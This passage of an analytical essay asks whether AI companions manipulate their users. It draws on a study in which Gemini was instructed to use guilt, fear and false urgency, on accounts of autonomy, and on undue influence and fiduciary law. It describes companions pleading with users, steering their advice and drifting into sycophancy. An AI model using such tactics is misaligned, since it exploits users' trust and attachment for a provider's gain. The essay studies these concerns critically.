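Gemini had less effect on what people did with real money. In the finance studies, 60% to 62% of those who talked to Gemini staked some of a bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 52% of those who read cards. Talking to Gemini made no statistically significant difference to how many people gave up bonus money for a political cause or a supplement. Results also varied by country, especially between India and the other two, so they may not hold elsewhere.

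The researchers used another AI model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when its instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not. Yet only slightly more people changed their minds about policy when Gemini had the manipulative instructions, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

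Telling the AI to manipulate people did seem to help on some other measures. It raised the share of people who switched supplements from 41% to 55%, and in finance it made people more likely to strengthen a preference they already had. But Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the tactics caused these gains.

People changed their minds less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged some group or cast doubt on people's sources of information. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, so these correlations don't show that guilt made people harder to persuade.

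A rule that bans a list of tactics would prohibit many appeals that fail and allow much of the influence that succeeds, because tactics are not consistently linked to success. When given only a goal, Gemini used none of the eight tactics in 91% of its replies about policy, and it still won over nearly half of its opponents.

The rule would also be hard to apply. The AI model used to detect tactics was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but it agreed with human labellers on only 57% of a harder set with many borderline replies. A ban could still be worthwhile, since trying to frighten or shame someone into a decision may wrong her even if she ignores the attempt. But counting tactics is a poor way to find out whether influence produced her choice, the subject of premise 3.

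Another result is more relevant to Nora's job. On policy and finance, participants' average agreement that Gemini had given them "a balanced and objective perspective" was between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5, although Gemini argued for one side throughout. They agreed about as much that its main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. Many people evidently did not notice that Gemini had taken a side, even when it used few of the tactics that a rule would forbid.

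These were short conversations between paid participants and a chatbot they had no history with, and the researchers did not study companionship or romance.

### Whose choice it is

Even if Nora's companion manipulated her, her choices may still have been autonomous, depending on what autonomy requires. Susser and colleagues think manipulation undermines autonomy because it covertly subverts a person's power to decide. Buss argues that a manipulator usually needs the other person to choose, and so leaves the choice to her. *Autonomy and online manipulation* likewise argues that a person can be manipulated while being fully autonomous, and that whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs empirical testing. A defender of premise 3 can answer that false beliefs make it harder for someone to achieve the aims she has chosen, which is a loss of autonomy of some kind.

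On one family of accounts, autonomy depends on whether a person endorses the desire she acts on. In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt contrasted two drug addicts who both crave the drug. One is happy to be moved by the craving, while the other wishes he weren't and so acts on a desire that is, in an important sense, not his own. By this test, Nora's decision about the job was autonomous if she wanted her concern for her father to guide her. Her decision to stay is more doubtful. She resembles the unwilling addict if she stayed while wishing that the plea didn't move her, but not if the plea changed her mind about what she wanted.

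Endorsement can itself result from influence, and a very capable partner might be able to produce it. On historical accounts, autonomy therefore also depends on how the desire came about. John Christman's test is whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how it formed. This test casts more doubt on the decision about the job. If Nora learned that the companion had searched for reasons against going, she might be untroubled because she still thought they were good reasons, or she might feel that the decision had never really been hers. She cannot apply the test until she knows how the companion chose its reasons, which is a good argument for telling her.

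On relational accounts, autonomy depends on a person's standing among other people, not just on the particular desire. Marina Oshana argues that someone who willingly becomes a slave is not autonomous, however content he is, because another person controls how he lives. Nora's autonomy would then depend on whether she has friends to consult, whether she can leave without losing too much, and whether anyone has the power to direct her life. A woman whose companion is her only confidant may lack autonomy even if it has never given her bad advice.

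This comes closest to the stronger version of premise 3, on which any influence invalidates Nora's choice if she could not have resisted it had it been adverse. But relational accounts are about how she lives, not about each decision separately. On such an account, she could have too little control over her life and still have chosen the premium plan. Her situation is also far from slavery, since nothing suggests that the companion controls how she lives, and she can close the app.

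### Verdicts on Nora and on emotional farewells

The accounts of manipulation disagree about all three of Nora's choices, and about emotional appeals that companions make when users say goodbye.

| Manipulation as | The upgrade | The job | The stay | Appeals at farewell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Perhaps, if she didn't recognise a sales pitch | Yes, if she took the advice for balanced | No, the plea was open | Usually no |
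| Inducing a faulty state of mind | Yes, if she pitied something that feels nothing | Yes, if she gave the reasons against going too much attention | Yes, if her guilt was unwarranted | Yes, if the feeling doesn't suit the facts |
| Pressure | Hardly | No | Yes | Yes for pleas, no for hints |
| Carelessness about reasons | Yes, if the provider tuned the message only to sell | Yes, if it would have argued the same way whatever was good for her | Yes, if the plea served only to keep her | Yes, if chosen only because they work |

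The bypassing account implies that the companion never manipulates its partner, which is more a reason to doubt the account than to excuse the companion. Anyone who replies to a plea has understood it and thought about it, and under this account that is enough to engage their reasoning.

An emotional appeal at a farewell is not manipulative just because it is emotional. A friend who says "I'll miss you" at an airport is telling the truth, and a little sadness is a fitting response. When an AI companion says it, whether it is manipulative on the faulty-state account depends on whether the system feels anything. On the pressure account this doesn't matter, because a plea can pressure someone even if the system feels nothing. But the pressure account fits poorly with the tactic that kept people talking longest in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, in which the companion hints that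 it has one more thing to say. Such a hint applies little pressure and is better described as a trick, at least when the companion has nothing worth hearing.

The companion's plea to Nora was open but hard to resist, so the objection to it is that it pressured her and went against her earlier judgement that she should go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses nearly the reverse case, in which a friend manipulates a woman into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to return. Many would say that the friend supports her autonomy, though it would have been better to find another way. Nora's relationship isn't abusive, but her companion used similar means to undo a decision she had reached by herself. Of Nora's three choices, staying is the one whose autonomy is most open to question, unless she really did change her mind.

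Premise 3, as stated, is therefore false as a claim about autonomy. It tests whether influence goes against the user's interests, but none of the three accounts of autonomy uses that test. A decision can be entirely her own even if she based it on honest advice that turned out badly. A plea can also move her against her own judgement while serving her interests. A defensible version of the premise would cover choices she makes against her own judgement under pressure, and choices that depend on a false belief about what the companion is trying to do. Her decision to stay may be the first kind, and her decision about the job may be the second.

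## How undue influence law judges decisions made under another's sway

English courts have long been willing to set aside some agreements that competent adults understood and signed. One ground is undue influence, which covers people who gave in to pressure and people whose trust someone abused. The doctrine belongs to equity, a body of rules that judges developed to correct injustices under the stricter common law. Courts in Australia and the United States apply versions of it. Nora's decisions raise both concerns, since she stayed after a plea and turned down a job on the advice of a companion she may have thought impartial.

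### How the intention was produced

The leading modern account of undue influence is Lord Nicholls's speech in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001). In that case the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, heard eight appeals about wives who had offered their share of the family home as security for the debts of their husbands or their husbands' companies. In seven of them, a bank was trying to take the home, and the wife argued that her husband had obtained her signature by undue influence.

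A wife can claim undue influence even if she fully intended to sign. Lord Nicholls explained that the court investigates "how the intention was produced", a phrase from an 1807 judgment. If someone produced it by unacceptable means, the transaction can't stand. The means are unacceptable when it would be unfair to treat the resulting consent as an expression of her free will. He thought a more precise test was impossible because people acquire and use influence in too many ways.

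He distinguished two broad forms of unacceptable conduct. One is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. In the other, one person comes to trust or depend on another so much that she tends to agree to whatever he proposes, and he takes unfair advantage of this without any threat and perhaps without any persuasion. In a case from 1881, an impoverished father got his inexperienced children to pledge their future property for his mortgage debts. The court had no direct evidence that he had pressed them, but the children won because they were still partly under his control, they seemed to know nothing about business, and he never came to court to defend himself.

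The second form could apply to AI companions. Lord Nicholls said it depends on whether one party placed enough trust in the other, not on whether their relationship belongs to a recognised type. He said the doctrine also protects vulnerable people from exploitation, and that no single word, such as trust, dependence or domination, describes every case.

In a passage that Hill (2025) quotes in *Undue Influence*, Lord Nicholls warned courts that influence is undue only when someone has misused it, not whenever it works. A husband who exaggerates his business's prospects is behaving as husbands do, and courts should not be quick to treat what he says as a misstatement. It is different if he describes the deal inaccurately, or if his wife relies on him to make the big financial decisions and he puts his own interests first.

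### When the stronger party has to explain

People who abuse trust seldom leave direct evidence of it. A person who alleges undue influence must prove it, but the House of Lords allowed her to do so indirectly. She must show that she placed trust in the other party, or that he had gained ascendancy over her, and that the transaction calls for an explanation because their relationship doesn't readily account for it. The court can then infer that he abused his influence. Lawyers call this a presumption of undue influence, but it is a way of weighing evidence, and he can defeat it by producing evidence that she decided freely.

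Courts decide which transactions call for an explanation using a test from *Allcard v Skinner*, an 1887 case about a woman who joined a religious sisterhood and gave nearly everything she owned to its mother superior. Lord Justice Lindley said that a small gift to a trusted person stands unless there is some proof that the recipient used their influence to get it. But the recipient has to justify a gift that is too large to be explained by friendship, family ties, charity or other ordinary motives. The woman still lost, because she waited about six years after leaving the sisterhood to sue.

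Lord Nicholls defended this condition as common sense. Without it, courts would presume undue influence whenever a child gave a parent a birthday present or a client agreed to pay a solicitor's reasonable fees. He added that the worse the deal is for the weaker party, the better the explanation has to be. But someone who can prove undue influence in another way can undo a transaction even if it did her no harm, though people rarely go to court over harmless transactions. Under the asymmetry argument, too, a choice can be invalid without being harmful.

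In a few relationships, the claimant doesn't have to prove that she trusted the other party. The law presumes that parents have influence over their children, guardians over wards, trustees over beneficiaries, solicitors over clients and doctors over patients, and the stronger party cannot dispute this. The law doesn't presume that the stronger party abused that influence, so a client who has only paid her solicitor's bill has no case, though one who has given him her house probably does.

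Marriage is not on this list, although judges knew that husbands often had influence over their wives and could abuse it. A wife may well give her husband a large benefit out of affection, so the size of the benefit is weaker evidence of undue influence. She may also gain from it, since a couple's finances are usually linked and the business whose debts she guarantees may support the family. A wife can still win, but she needs evidence that her husband took unfair advantage of her.

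### When good advice makes no difference

Stronger parties often try to protect a transaction by sending the weaker party to an independent solicitor. Lord Nicholls expected a solicitor's advice to give the weaker party a proper understanding of the transaction. But a person can fully understand a transaction and still enter it under someone's influence, so the court has to decide in each case whether the advice had an "emancipating effect" that freed the weaker party from that influence.

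It had no such effect in the High Court of Australia's *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017). Mr Kennedy, a 67-year-old property developer with at least A$18 million, met Ms Thorne online in 2006. (Both names are pseudonyms.) She was 36, had no substantial assets, and moved to Australia to marry him. He had told her early on that she would have to sign a paper because his money was for his children. She learned what the paper contained only ten days before the wedding, when her family had flown in and the guests had their invitations. He said there would be no wedding unless she signed.

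Under the agreement, Ms Thorne would get nothing if the couple separated within three years, and A$50,000 if they separated later without children. Her own solicitor urged her not to sign and, as Ms Thorne understood it, called the agreement the worst she had ever seen. Ms Thorne signed it four days before the wedding, and signed a nearly identical one about six weeks later, again against her solicitor's advice. The couple separated in 2011.

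All seven judges set both agreements aside, and five of them found undue influence. They accepted the trial judge's list of six circumstances that had left Ms Thorne feeling powerless. She was much poorer than Mr Kennedy, had no permanent right to live in Australia, relied on him for everything, was attached to him and hoped for a child, had prepared herself emotionally for marriage, and faced a very public wedding. The solicitor's warning helped her case, because signing terms she knew to be terrible suggested that she was not acting on her own judgement.

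The court did not treat inequality as enough by itself. When Mr Kennedy's executors argued that the trial judge had relied only on the couple's unequal bargaining power, the majority pointed to the six circumstances and the unfair terms. It also refused to presume that one fiancé has influence over the other, because people become engaged in such varied circumstances. Courts therefore largely agree with most philosophers of consent that a gap between partners matters because of what one of them does with it or how it affects the other's judgement.

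The solicitor's advice did not free Ms Thorne. Similarly, if Nora was afraid of disappointing the companion, a friend's warning that its message was a sales pitch might do little to help her.

### The house that Diprose bought

Courts can also set aside a transaction for unconscionable dealing, even when the weaker party's will was her own. This doctrine applies when one party has a special disadvantage that seriously affects her ability to judge her own interests, and the other takes unfair advantage of it. Generally, the stronger party must be shown to have known about the disadvantage, or to have been in a position where they should have known. Being poorer or worse at bargaining does not count as a special disadvantage.

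Australian Contract Law's *Louth v Diprose*, a case summary that quotes the judgments at length, describes a famous Australian case involving unrequited love. The solicitor Louis Diprose became infatuated with Carol Louth after they met in 1981. She turned down his proposal and moved to Adelaide. He followed her there, wrote her love poems and paid some of her bills. In 1985 he paid A$58,000 for the house she was renting from her brother-in-law and, at her insistence, put it in her name. Three years later they fell out and he sued to get it back.

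Louth had told Diprose that she was going to lose the house and would kill herself if she did. The trial judge found that she was under no real pressure to leave. Her brother-in-law had only remarked that she could not assume she would live there forever. The judge concluded that she had manufactured an "atmosphere of crisis" to get the money, knowing how emotionally dependent Diprose was on her. He thought this amounted to undue influence as well as unconscionable conduct, but Diprose relied only on unconscionable conduct in the High Court, which ruled for him six to one in 1992. Justice Deane stressed that the law was there to stop someone from victimising Diprose, not to save him from his own foolishness.

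Justice Toohey, who dissented, saw the facts very differently. In his account, Louth had never pretended to love Diprose, and Diprose was a practising solicitor who knew what it meant to give away a house and had plenty of time to think about it. Toohey also did not accept that the evidence showed a manufactured crisis. He thought Diprose was emotionally involved with Louth, but not dependent on her in any sense that mattered legally. *Love as a Disadvantage in Law* also starts from this case, and argues for a more realistic view of how love relates to economic exchange.

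Toohey's account would be hard to answer if Louth had told the truth about the house. Diprose would then have been a generous man whose love she did not return, and people in love often knowingly make poor bargains. The majority's decision therefore gives little help to a user who spends too much on a companion she adores. It helps more if the companion invents an emergency. For example, if it threatened to kill itself unless she bought an upgrade, her case would look a lot like Diprose's.

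Louth was honest about her feelings but, according to the trial judge, dishonest about the house. An AI companion might instead describe its premium plan accurately but give a false impression of its feelings. A court would have to decide whether that could also amount to exploitation.

### Impaired consent or wrongdoing

Judges and scholars disagree about why undue influence makes a transaction voidable. The answer matters for premise 3 of the asymmetry argument, that the user's choice is itself defective.

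On one view, undue influence impairs the weaker party's consent. In *Thorne v Kennedy*, the five High Court of Australia judges who found undue influence asked how far Ms Thorne was constrained in assessing her alternatives and deciding between them. According to the court, the pressure on her did not have to be improper and she did not have to become an automaton, but the effect of another person's will on her mind had to leave her judgement markedly below standard.

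Justice Gordon also thought that the doctrine was about impaired judgement, but found that Ms Thorne's judgement was intact. Ms Thorne understood the agreement and believed, correctly, that she had to sign it or lose the relationship. Gordon held that neither having few options nor being deeply committed to a life with someone is the same as having an impaired will. Gordon therefore set the agreements aside only because Mr Kennedy had exploited Ms Thorne's position.

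Gordon's distinction is good, but understanding one's options correctly does not make consent valid. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint also understands his options, but his consent is invalid because the robber had no right to put him in that situation. This suggests that at least some of the fault in Ms Thorne's case lay in how Mr Kennedy had arranged her choices rather than in how she made them.

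Lord Nicholls's speech supports a view based on wrongdoing, since he described undue influence as influence that someone has misused. A third view is that courts intervene to prevent abuse, without having to find that it happened. In the High Court of Australia case *Johnson v Buttress* (1936), a 67-year-old man who could not read had transferred his only land to a relative of his wife. She had to show that the gift was his free and well-understood act, and she failed. Bigwood (2026) points out in *Rescuing 'Fiduciary' Undue Influence Law in Australia?* that most of the judges set the transfer aside although they could not find that she had actually used her influence over him. A strict rule of this kind removes the temptation to abuse trust.

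Bigwood thinks the majority in *Thorne v Kennedy* implicitly abandoned this preventive approach by treating the presumption as ordinary evidence that undue influence occurred. He is also unconvinced by *Wu v Wu* (2024), in which an appeal court in Canberra said the older approach had survived. That court described the doctrine as protection against abuse of power but also said it focused on the quality of the weaker party's consent. Bigwood asks why a doctrine's focus would differ from its basis.

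If undue influence law is based on impaired consent, a successful claim is evidence that the claimant's choice was not fully her own. But if it is based on wrongdoing or prevention, a court could cancel Nora's premium plan even though she had chosen it freely. The law therefore supports premise 3 only on the first view. Even then, a person must have largely subordinated her will to someone else's, which is much more than following the advice of a partner who argues better.

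American law combines elements of these views. Section 177 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law by the American Law Institute, defines undue influence as unfair persuasion. The person persuaded must be under the persuader's domination, or their relationship must justify her in assuming that the persuader will not act against her welfare. An English claimant, by contrast, can win without pointing to any act of persuasion. But according to section 177's official commentary, the ultimate question is whether the means used seriously impaired the persuaded person's free and competent judgement.

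The part of section 177 about relationships fits AI companions quite well. A woman who downloads an app that promises a loving partner has some reason to assume that it will not work against her. A provider could reply that adults know an app is a commercial product, but that reply is weaker if the companion has told her for a year that it cares only about her happiness.

### The dearer plan, the job and the stay

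Suppose Nora asked an English court to undo her upgrade. She would first have to show that she trusted the companion or that it had gained ascendancy over her. Her year of daily conversation would help, but the provider might answer that she trusted the companion with her feelings but not her finances. The next step would depend largely on how much she paid. The sums below are invented, as are her income of $60,000 a year and her savings of $40,000.

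| What Nora agrees to pay | Does it call for an explanation? | Likely position in court |
|---|---|---|
| $60 more a month for a longer memory | No, people often pay this much for a service they use daily | She must prove that the provider or companion misused its influence |
| $2,000 for lifetime membership | Probably not, if other users pay the same and the service is likely to last | Much the same, unless the companion misdescribed the offer |
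| $15,000 in a year on virtual gifts for the companion | Probably, since she gets little in return | The provider has to show that she chose freely |
| $40,000 to stop the companion from being "deleted" | Yes, it takes all her savings | The provider needs a very good explanation, and the threat may itself be improper pressure |

Her actual upgrade is in the top row, so the court would probably let it stand. The companion's remark that it hates losing parts of their conversations might count as the kind of exaggeration Lord Nicholls tolerated in husbands. If it had falsely told her that the cheaper plan was about to erase everything she had written, she would have a much better case.

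The larger sums raise the question of whether love for an AI companion is an "ordinary motive". If it is, the most attached users would have the weakest claims, because their affection would explain even enormous payments. The reasoning about marriage gives a court some grounds to reject that result. A wife who guarantees her husband's debts may share in his success, and what she gives him stays in the family, whereas the $15,000 Nora spends on virtual gifts goes to a company whose profits she won't share.

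Ruinous spending alone would not prove undue influence, though. Courts do not automatically return the ruinous sums people spend on hobbies and gambling. In 2013 the High Court of Australia unanimously rejected a man's claim that a casino had knowingly exploited his pathological urge to gamble.

The doctrine also does little to protect people from being influenced into small payments. If a provider used its companions' influence to sell a million users a $60-a-month upgrade, it would take in $60 million a month, but no user's payment would be large enough to call for an explanation. Each user would therefore have to prove undue influence without the presumption, and few would sue over $60.

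Nora would have an advantage over most claimants because the whole courtship is in writing. The trial judge in *Louth v Diprose* had to rely partly on his impressions of the couple as witnesses to decide what they had said to each other. Nora's judge could read every message, and perhaps the instructions the provider gave the companion and the results of any tests of which messages sold the most upgrades. These records could be far better evidence of how her intention was produced than two people's memories of an argument.

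Nora's decision about the job is much harder to bring within the doctrine. Courts use it to set aside contracts and gifts, and she made neither. She turned down an offer, and cancelling her refusal would not oblige the firm to make the offer again. Suppose she had instead sold her flat on the companion's advice, to a stranger who paid a fair price and knew nothing about the companion. A court would be very unlikely to take the flat away from the buyer. The advice may still have been wrong, perhaps because the provider owed her a duty of loyalty, but undue influence would give her no remedy.

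Staying involves some transactions because the provider keeps charging her. A court could in principle order the provider to return money she paid because of undue influence, but it could not give back the time she spent and would not declare the relationship invalid. Even in *Thorne v Kennedy*, the judges set aside only the financial agreements, not the marriage.

Nora's reasons for staying also look much weaker than Ms Thorne's reasons for signing. If Ms Thorne had refused, she could have lost her home and her right to remain in Australia as well as the man she loved. Nora stood to lose the companion and a year of shared memories. Her attachment matters, but it resembles only one or two of the six circumstances on the trial judge's list. Someone who had given up her friends for her companion and relied on it for nearly everything would be closer to Ms Thorne's position.

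### Whose influence and whose benefit

Usually, the person with the influence also gets the benefit, as the father of the inexperienced children did. An AI companion cannot own money or be a party to a contract, so the benefit goes to its provider. Nora trusts the companion, but the provider receives her $70 a month.

Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, observe that these systems offer expertise and use personal data to help people make decisions, which also raises the concern that people may come under undue influence through them. But courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans. Paterson and Bant describe an AI system as non-sentient and pursuing purposes that humans have defined.

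That last point suggests treating the companion's influence as the provider's own. A company that posts a misleading sales letter cannot blame the printer, and a provider that builds and runs a companion has much more control over what the companion writes. This approach does not require the companion to have a mind. Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* discusses a proposal by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin to regard AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and to judge them by objective standards instead of their state of mind.

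How easily the doctrine applies here depends on why undue influence matters. If the basis is impaired consent, the court can look mainly at whether Nora's judgement was impaired. If it is wrongdoing, the court has to find some fault in the provider, such as training the companion to exploit attachment or ignoring evidence that it was doing so. A provider might be blameless at first if its companion had unexpectedly learned to plead with users, but not after the provider had read users' complaints about the pleading.

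A court could instead treat the companion as a third party whose influence benefited the provider. There are human precedents for this. In *Wu v Wu*, an 85-year-old man who spoke poor English and habitually deferred to his wife joined her in giving their house to one of their daughters. Bigwood explains that the daughter lost half of it because of her mother's undue influence, whether or not the daughter had known about that influence. She had paid nothing for the house, so her claim to keep it was weak. By the same logic, if a companion unduly influenced its user to give her savings to a charity, the charity might have to return them even if it had never heard of the companion.

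A provider is in a better position than the daughter because it supplies a service in return for the money. Courts give more protection to people who paid for what they received, unless they had reason to suspect undue influence. In the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025), a woman began a relationship while she was emotionally vulnerable. Her partner, Mr Bishop, persuaded her to exchange her mortgage-free home and savings for a property he was building. He later remortgaged that property for £384,000, and part of the money paid his own debts.

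Linklaters' note on the case, *Supreme Court extends application of the Etridge Protocol*, explains the court's rule. When a couple take out a non-commercial loan together and more than a trivial part of it benefits only one of them, the lender must make sure that the other gets independent legal advice. This duty applies even if the lender doesn't know that anyone has misused their influence. *Banks Beware!* (Madge-Wyld and Allan, 2025) reports that the judgment starts from the fact that some non-commercial relationships carry a heightened risk of undue influence.

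This rule is about lenders, and courts would have to extend it considerably to reach companies that run AI companions. But the reasoning behind it applies more strongly to those companies. A bank sees little of a couple's life beyond their loan application, while the provider of an AI companion designs one of the partners, stores the conversations and receives the whole payment. Section 177 of the Restatement would let a contract stand despite a third party's undue influence if the other side gave value in good faith and had no reason to know about the influence. A provider that measures how its companion's messages affect sales would find it hard to meet that condition.

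## What a stronger party owes under fiduciary ethics

Fiduciary ethics concerns the stronger party's duties, whereas undue influence cases usually depend on how the weaker party came to agree. A fiduciary is someone entrusted with another person's interests who must put those interests before their own, as a trustee must when managing a child's inheritance. A trustee can break this duty even if the child is content and loses no money. If companies that provide AI companions have similar duties, Nora may have a complaint about how her provider treated her even though her choices were valid.

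### The duties and their basis

The central duty is loyalty. Someone selling a used car must not lie about it but may hold out for the best price, whereas a fiduciary must act for the other person's benefit. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the phrase "self-serving to other-serving" to describe this shift. A fiduciary therefore may not profit from the position without permission, and must avoid situations where their own interests conflict with the other person's.

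English judges have strictly enforced the ban on unauthorised profit. In a 1726 case, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him give up the lease and its profits, even though the landlord would not have granted it to the child. The judge feared that if trustees could take leases for themselves after a landlord refused to renew, few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries.

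*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) gives the example of a trustee who puts trust money into a venture she personally profits from. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because her judgement was compromised when she made the decision. Fiduciaries must eliminate a conflict of interest if they can. If they can't, they must neutralise it so it does not affect their judgement, and if that is impossible too, they must stop the activity that creates it.

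Lange adds three more duties. Care requires the fiduciary to gather the information they need and make competent decisions. Candour means telling the other person the important facts she needs to protect herself, both at the start and when something changes. Good faith means using one's authority only for purposes that fit the relationship. A trustee who invests skilfully but chooses investments to suit her own ideology breaches good faith, even if the beneficiary gets richer.

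Vulnerability is part of the reason for these duties. A patient can't easily check whether she needs an operation, so a dishonest surgeon could sell her a useless one. But power over a vulnerable person is not enough to make someone a fiduciary, since employers have a great deal of power over their staff and are not their fiduciaries. Lange thinks a party becomes a fiduciary through an undertaking, which is a commitment, in words or by conduct, to look after someone who has good reason to count on it.

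Lange argues that a provider can give such an undertaking through design, by building a companion that seems attentive, constant and concerned for the user and so invites her to rely on it. The more the companion encourages her to disclose, and the longer the relationship is meant to last, the more the provider owes her. This is plausible, but a human suitor can be attentive and concerned for months without becoming anyone's fiduciary. The argument is stronger when the provider also presents the companion as a source of advice or support.

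### Why therapists may not date their clients

Professionals who owe fiduciary duties are often forbidden to become romantically involved with a client, even if the client is willing. These bans are relevant to AI companions because the same companion may listen to a person's troubles, give her advice and act as her lover.

US psychologists may not have sex with current therapy clients, or with former ones for at least two years after therapy ends. Even then, they may do so only in the most unusual circumstances and must show that they are not exploiting the former client. The American Psychological Association's draft revision of its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) keeps the two-year wait and also covers sexualised text messages. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code makes counsellors wait five years, up from two before 2005. One of the people responsible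 for the change told *Counseling Today* that the number might look arbitrary, but that they wanted counsellors to have more time to reflect.

Psychiatrists have the strictest rule. In Psychiatric News' *Ethics Boundary Not Always Clear in Encounters With Ex-Patients*, an adviser to their ethics committee paraphrased it as "once a patient, always a patient". Other doctors follow the American Medical Association's *Romantic or Sexual Relationships with Patients* (2022), which sets no fixed waiting period for relationships with former patients. Pennsylvania Courts' *Rule 1.8 Conflict of Interest* is typical of the rules for lawyers, except that it expressly includes "communications of a sexual nature".

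| US profession | Romance with a current client? | Romance with a former client? |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | No | Never |
| Counsellors | No | Not for five years after the last professional contact |
| Psychologists who give therapy | No | Not for two years, and very rarely after that |
| Doctors in general | No | Not if the doctor exploits trust, knowledge, emotions or influence gained from treating the patient |
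| Lawyers | Only if the relationship began before the legal work | The rule covers only current clients |

One reason for these bans is that an affair can impair the professional's judgement. A doctor in love with a patient may not assess her symptoms objectively. Stinson, a law firm, gives the same reason for the lawyers' rule and adds that an affair makes it unclear which of a client's remarks are confidential.

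Another reason is that treatment can help produce the client's feelings. The American College of Physicians, quoted in MDedge's *Sexual relationships between doctors and patients*, has said that "dependency, trust, and transference", along with unequal power, make patients more vulnerable. Transference is the patient's redirected feelings, which Freud told analysts never to return. A therapist listens closely, asks for little and knows the patient's secrets, so a patient may fall in love with someone she has met only in that role. Her love may be sincere, but a therapist who acts on it takes advantage of the treatment that helped produce it. The feelings can also continue after treatment ends, which helps explain the waiting periods.

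Under the bans on intimate relationships between therapists and patients, the therapist has a duty to refuse even an enthusiastic patient. This duty doesn't depend on patients being unable to consent, so the bans avoid the objection that Rees and Ichikawa raised against treating a competent student as if she were unable to choose.

### Whether an adviser can also be a lover

An AI companion listens closely, asks for little and knows the user's secrets, so the user may well develop feelings for it like those of a patient for a therapist. Several of the professional rules cover messages as well as physical contact, so the companion's lack of a body doesn't by itself make the rules irrelevant.

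A romantic manner could make an AI partner's advice less reliable, though presumably not because the software becomes infatuated, as a doctor might with a patient. When Kirk and colleagues made a model warmer, it also became much more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear. The provider has a reason not to fix this if users who feel adored keep paying.

It may still be acceptable for a companion that gives advice to be a lover, since spouses advise each other about jobs, money and illness all the time. An affair with a therapist is different because the patient came for help and the therapist turned her need for it into a sexual relationship. It also matters which relationship came first. Lawyers may represent someone they were already sleeping with, and Stinson explains that the official commentary on their rule treats the dangers as smaller in that case. But psychologists and counsellors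 may not take on a former lover as a therapy client, probably because therapy depends heavily on the therapist's detachment.

A chatbot sold as a therapist that begins a romance with its user comes very close to doing what the professions forbid. So does a general chatbot that starts to flirt with someone after she has confided in it about her depression for months. A companion sold as a lover from the start, as Nora's may have been, is more like a spouse when it discusses a job offer, but it should not also present itself as its user's therapist. The analogy supports keeping romance apart from therapy, but not from all advice.

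### From platforms to AI companions

Scholars began applying fiduciary ideas to technology companies long before chatbots could pass as romantic partners. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* traces the proposal to the Canadian scholar Ian Kerr, who wrote in 2001 that some relationships between online services and their users had all the elements of a fiduciary one. Jack Balkin later developed the best-known version, arguing that companies holding large amounts of personal data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties to users like those that doctors and lawyers owe to people who confide in them. According to Marks, the idea shaped academic debate but never took hold in law.

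Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company cannot be loyal to its users while its directors owe duties to shareholders who profit from exploiting those users. Lange also mentions that they worried duties to users would be hard to enforce at scale and that the fiduciary label might crowd out stronger regulation.

Having shareholders does not rule out a duty of loyalty to users. Companies that manage other people's investments have shareholders too, and still owe loyalty to their clients. Directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, adds that law firms and medical practices could also have called such duties unworkable, yet they operate under them.

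Lange points out that a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a firm can abolish the commission and keep the adviser. But if a provider trains its companion to keep people talking or paying, the conflict of interest is part of how the companion talks. Khan and Pozen's objection is strongest here, because the provider can't serve its users by adding a disclosure without changing the training.

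Loyalty requires training a companion on evidence that users actually benefit. User satisfaction is an imperfect guide to benefit, so relying on it is at first a question of competence rather than loyalty. In Lange's view, it becomes disloyal if the provider learns that the measure is misleading and keeps it because fixing it would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue involve a conflict of interest from the start. Lange suggests separating the staff responsible for those measures from the staff who design how the system treats users, and having outsiders review the training. If these steps can't keep the commercial interest out of the companion's behaviour, the provider must stop the conflicted activity. Many companion apps might have to change their business model to comply.

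In *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, DiPaola and Calo imagine an app that learns how a user flirts and then offers erotic chat as a premium feature late at night, when he is most susceptible. To remove some of the incentive for such offers, they propose letting people pay a higher price upfront instead of a subscription. A company that has already been paid in full has less reason to exploit the user this way, but it also has less reason to keep the companion running, so the provider would need a separate obligation to support it.

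Ayres and Balkin have since proposed objective standards for AI systems, including fiduciary standards for systems that do a fiduciary's job. Marks accepts much of their proposal but thinks it leaves open when an AI system is doing such a job.

Marks argues that the information fiduciary proposal failed because platforms lacked three things that fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, meaningful delegation by the user, and vulnerability based on trust. A social network has no specific task to do for a user, but AI systems marketed as advisers, therapists or companions may have one. To decide whether fiduciary duties apply, a court would look at how the company marketed and designed the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people rely on it.

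The system's words can therefore create duties for the company that deployed it. Suppose a companion has told its user for a year that it will always look out for her. On Marks's view, the company could owe her loyalty, care and confidentiality within the role the companion took on, even if its standard terms of service disclaim these duties. Marks thinks courts could reach that result without new legislation.

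This is a good argument about an AI system that manages someone's savings. It is weaker for companions, mainly because it requires delegation, and Nora never asked her companion to decide anything for her. She did tell it her secrets, which is a good reason for a duty of confidentiality but a less obvious reason for a general duty to advance her interests. Lange's approach avoids this problem by relying on the provider's control over the companion, but it then depends almost entirely on whether showing affection counts as undertaking to act for someone.

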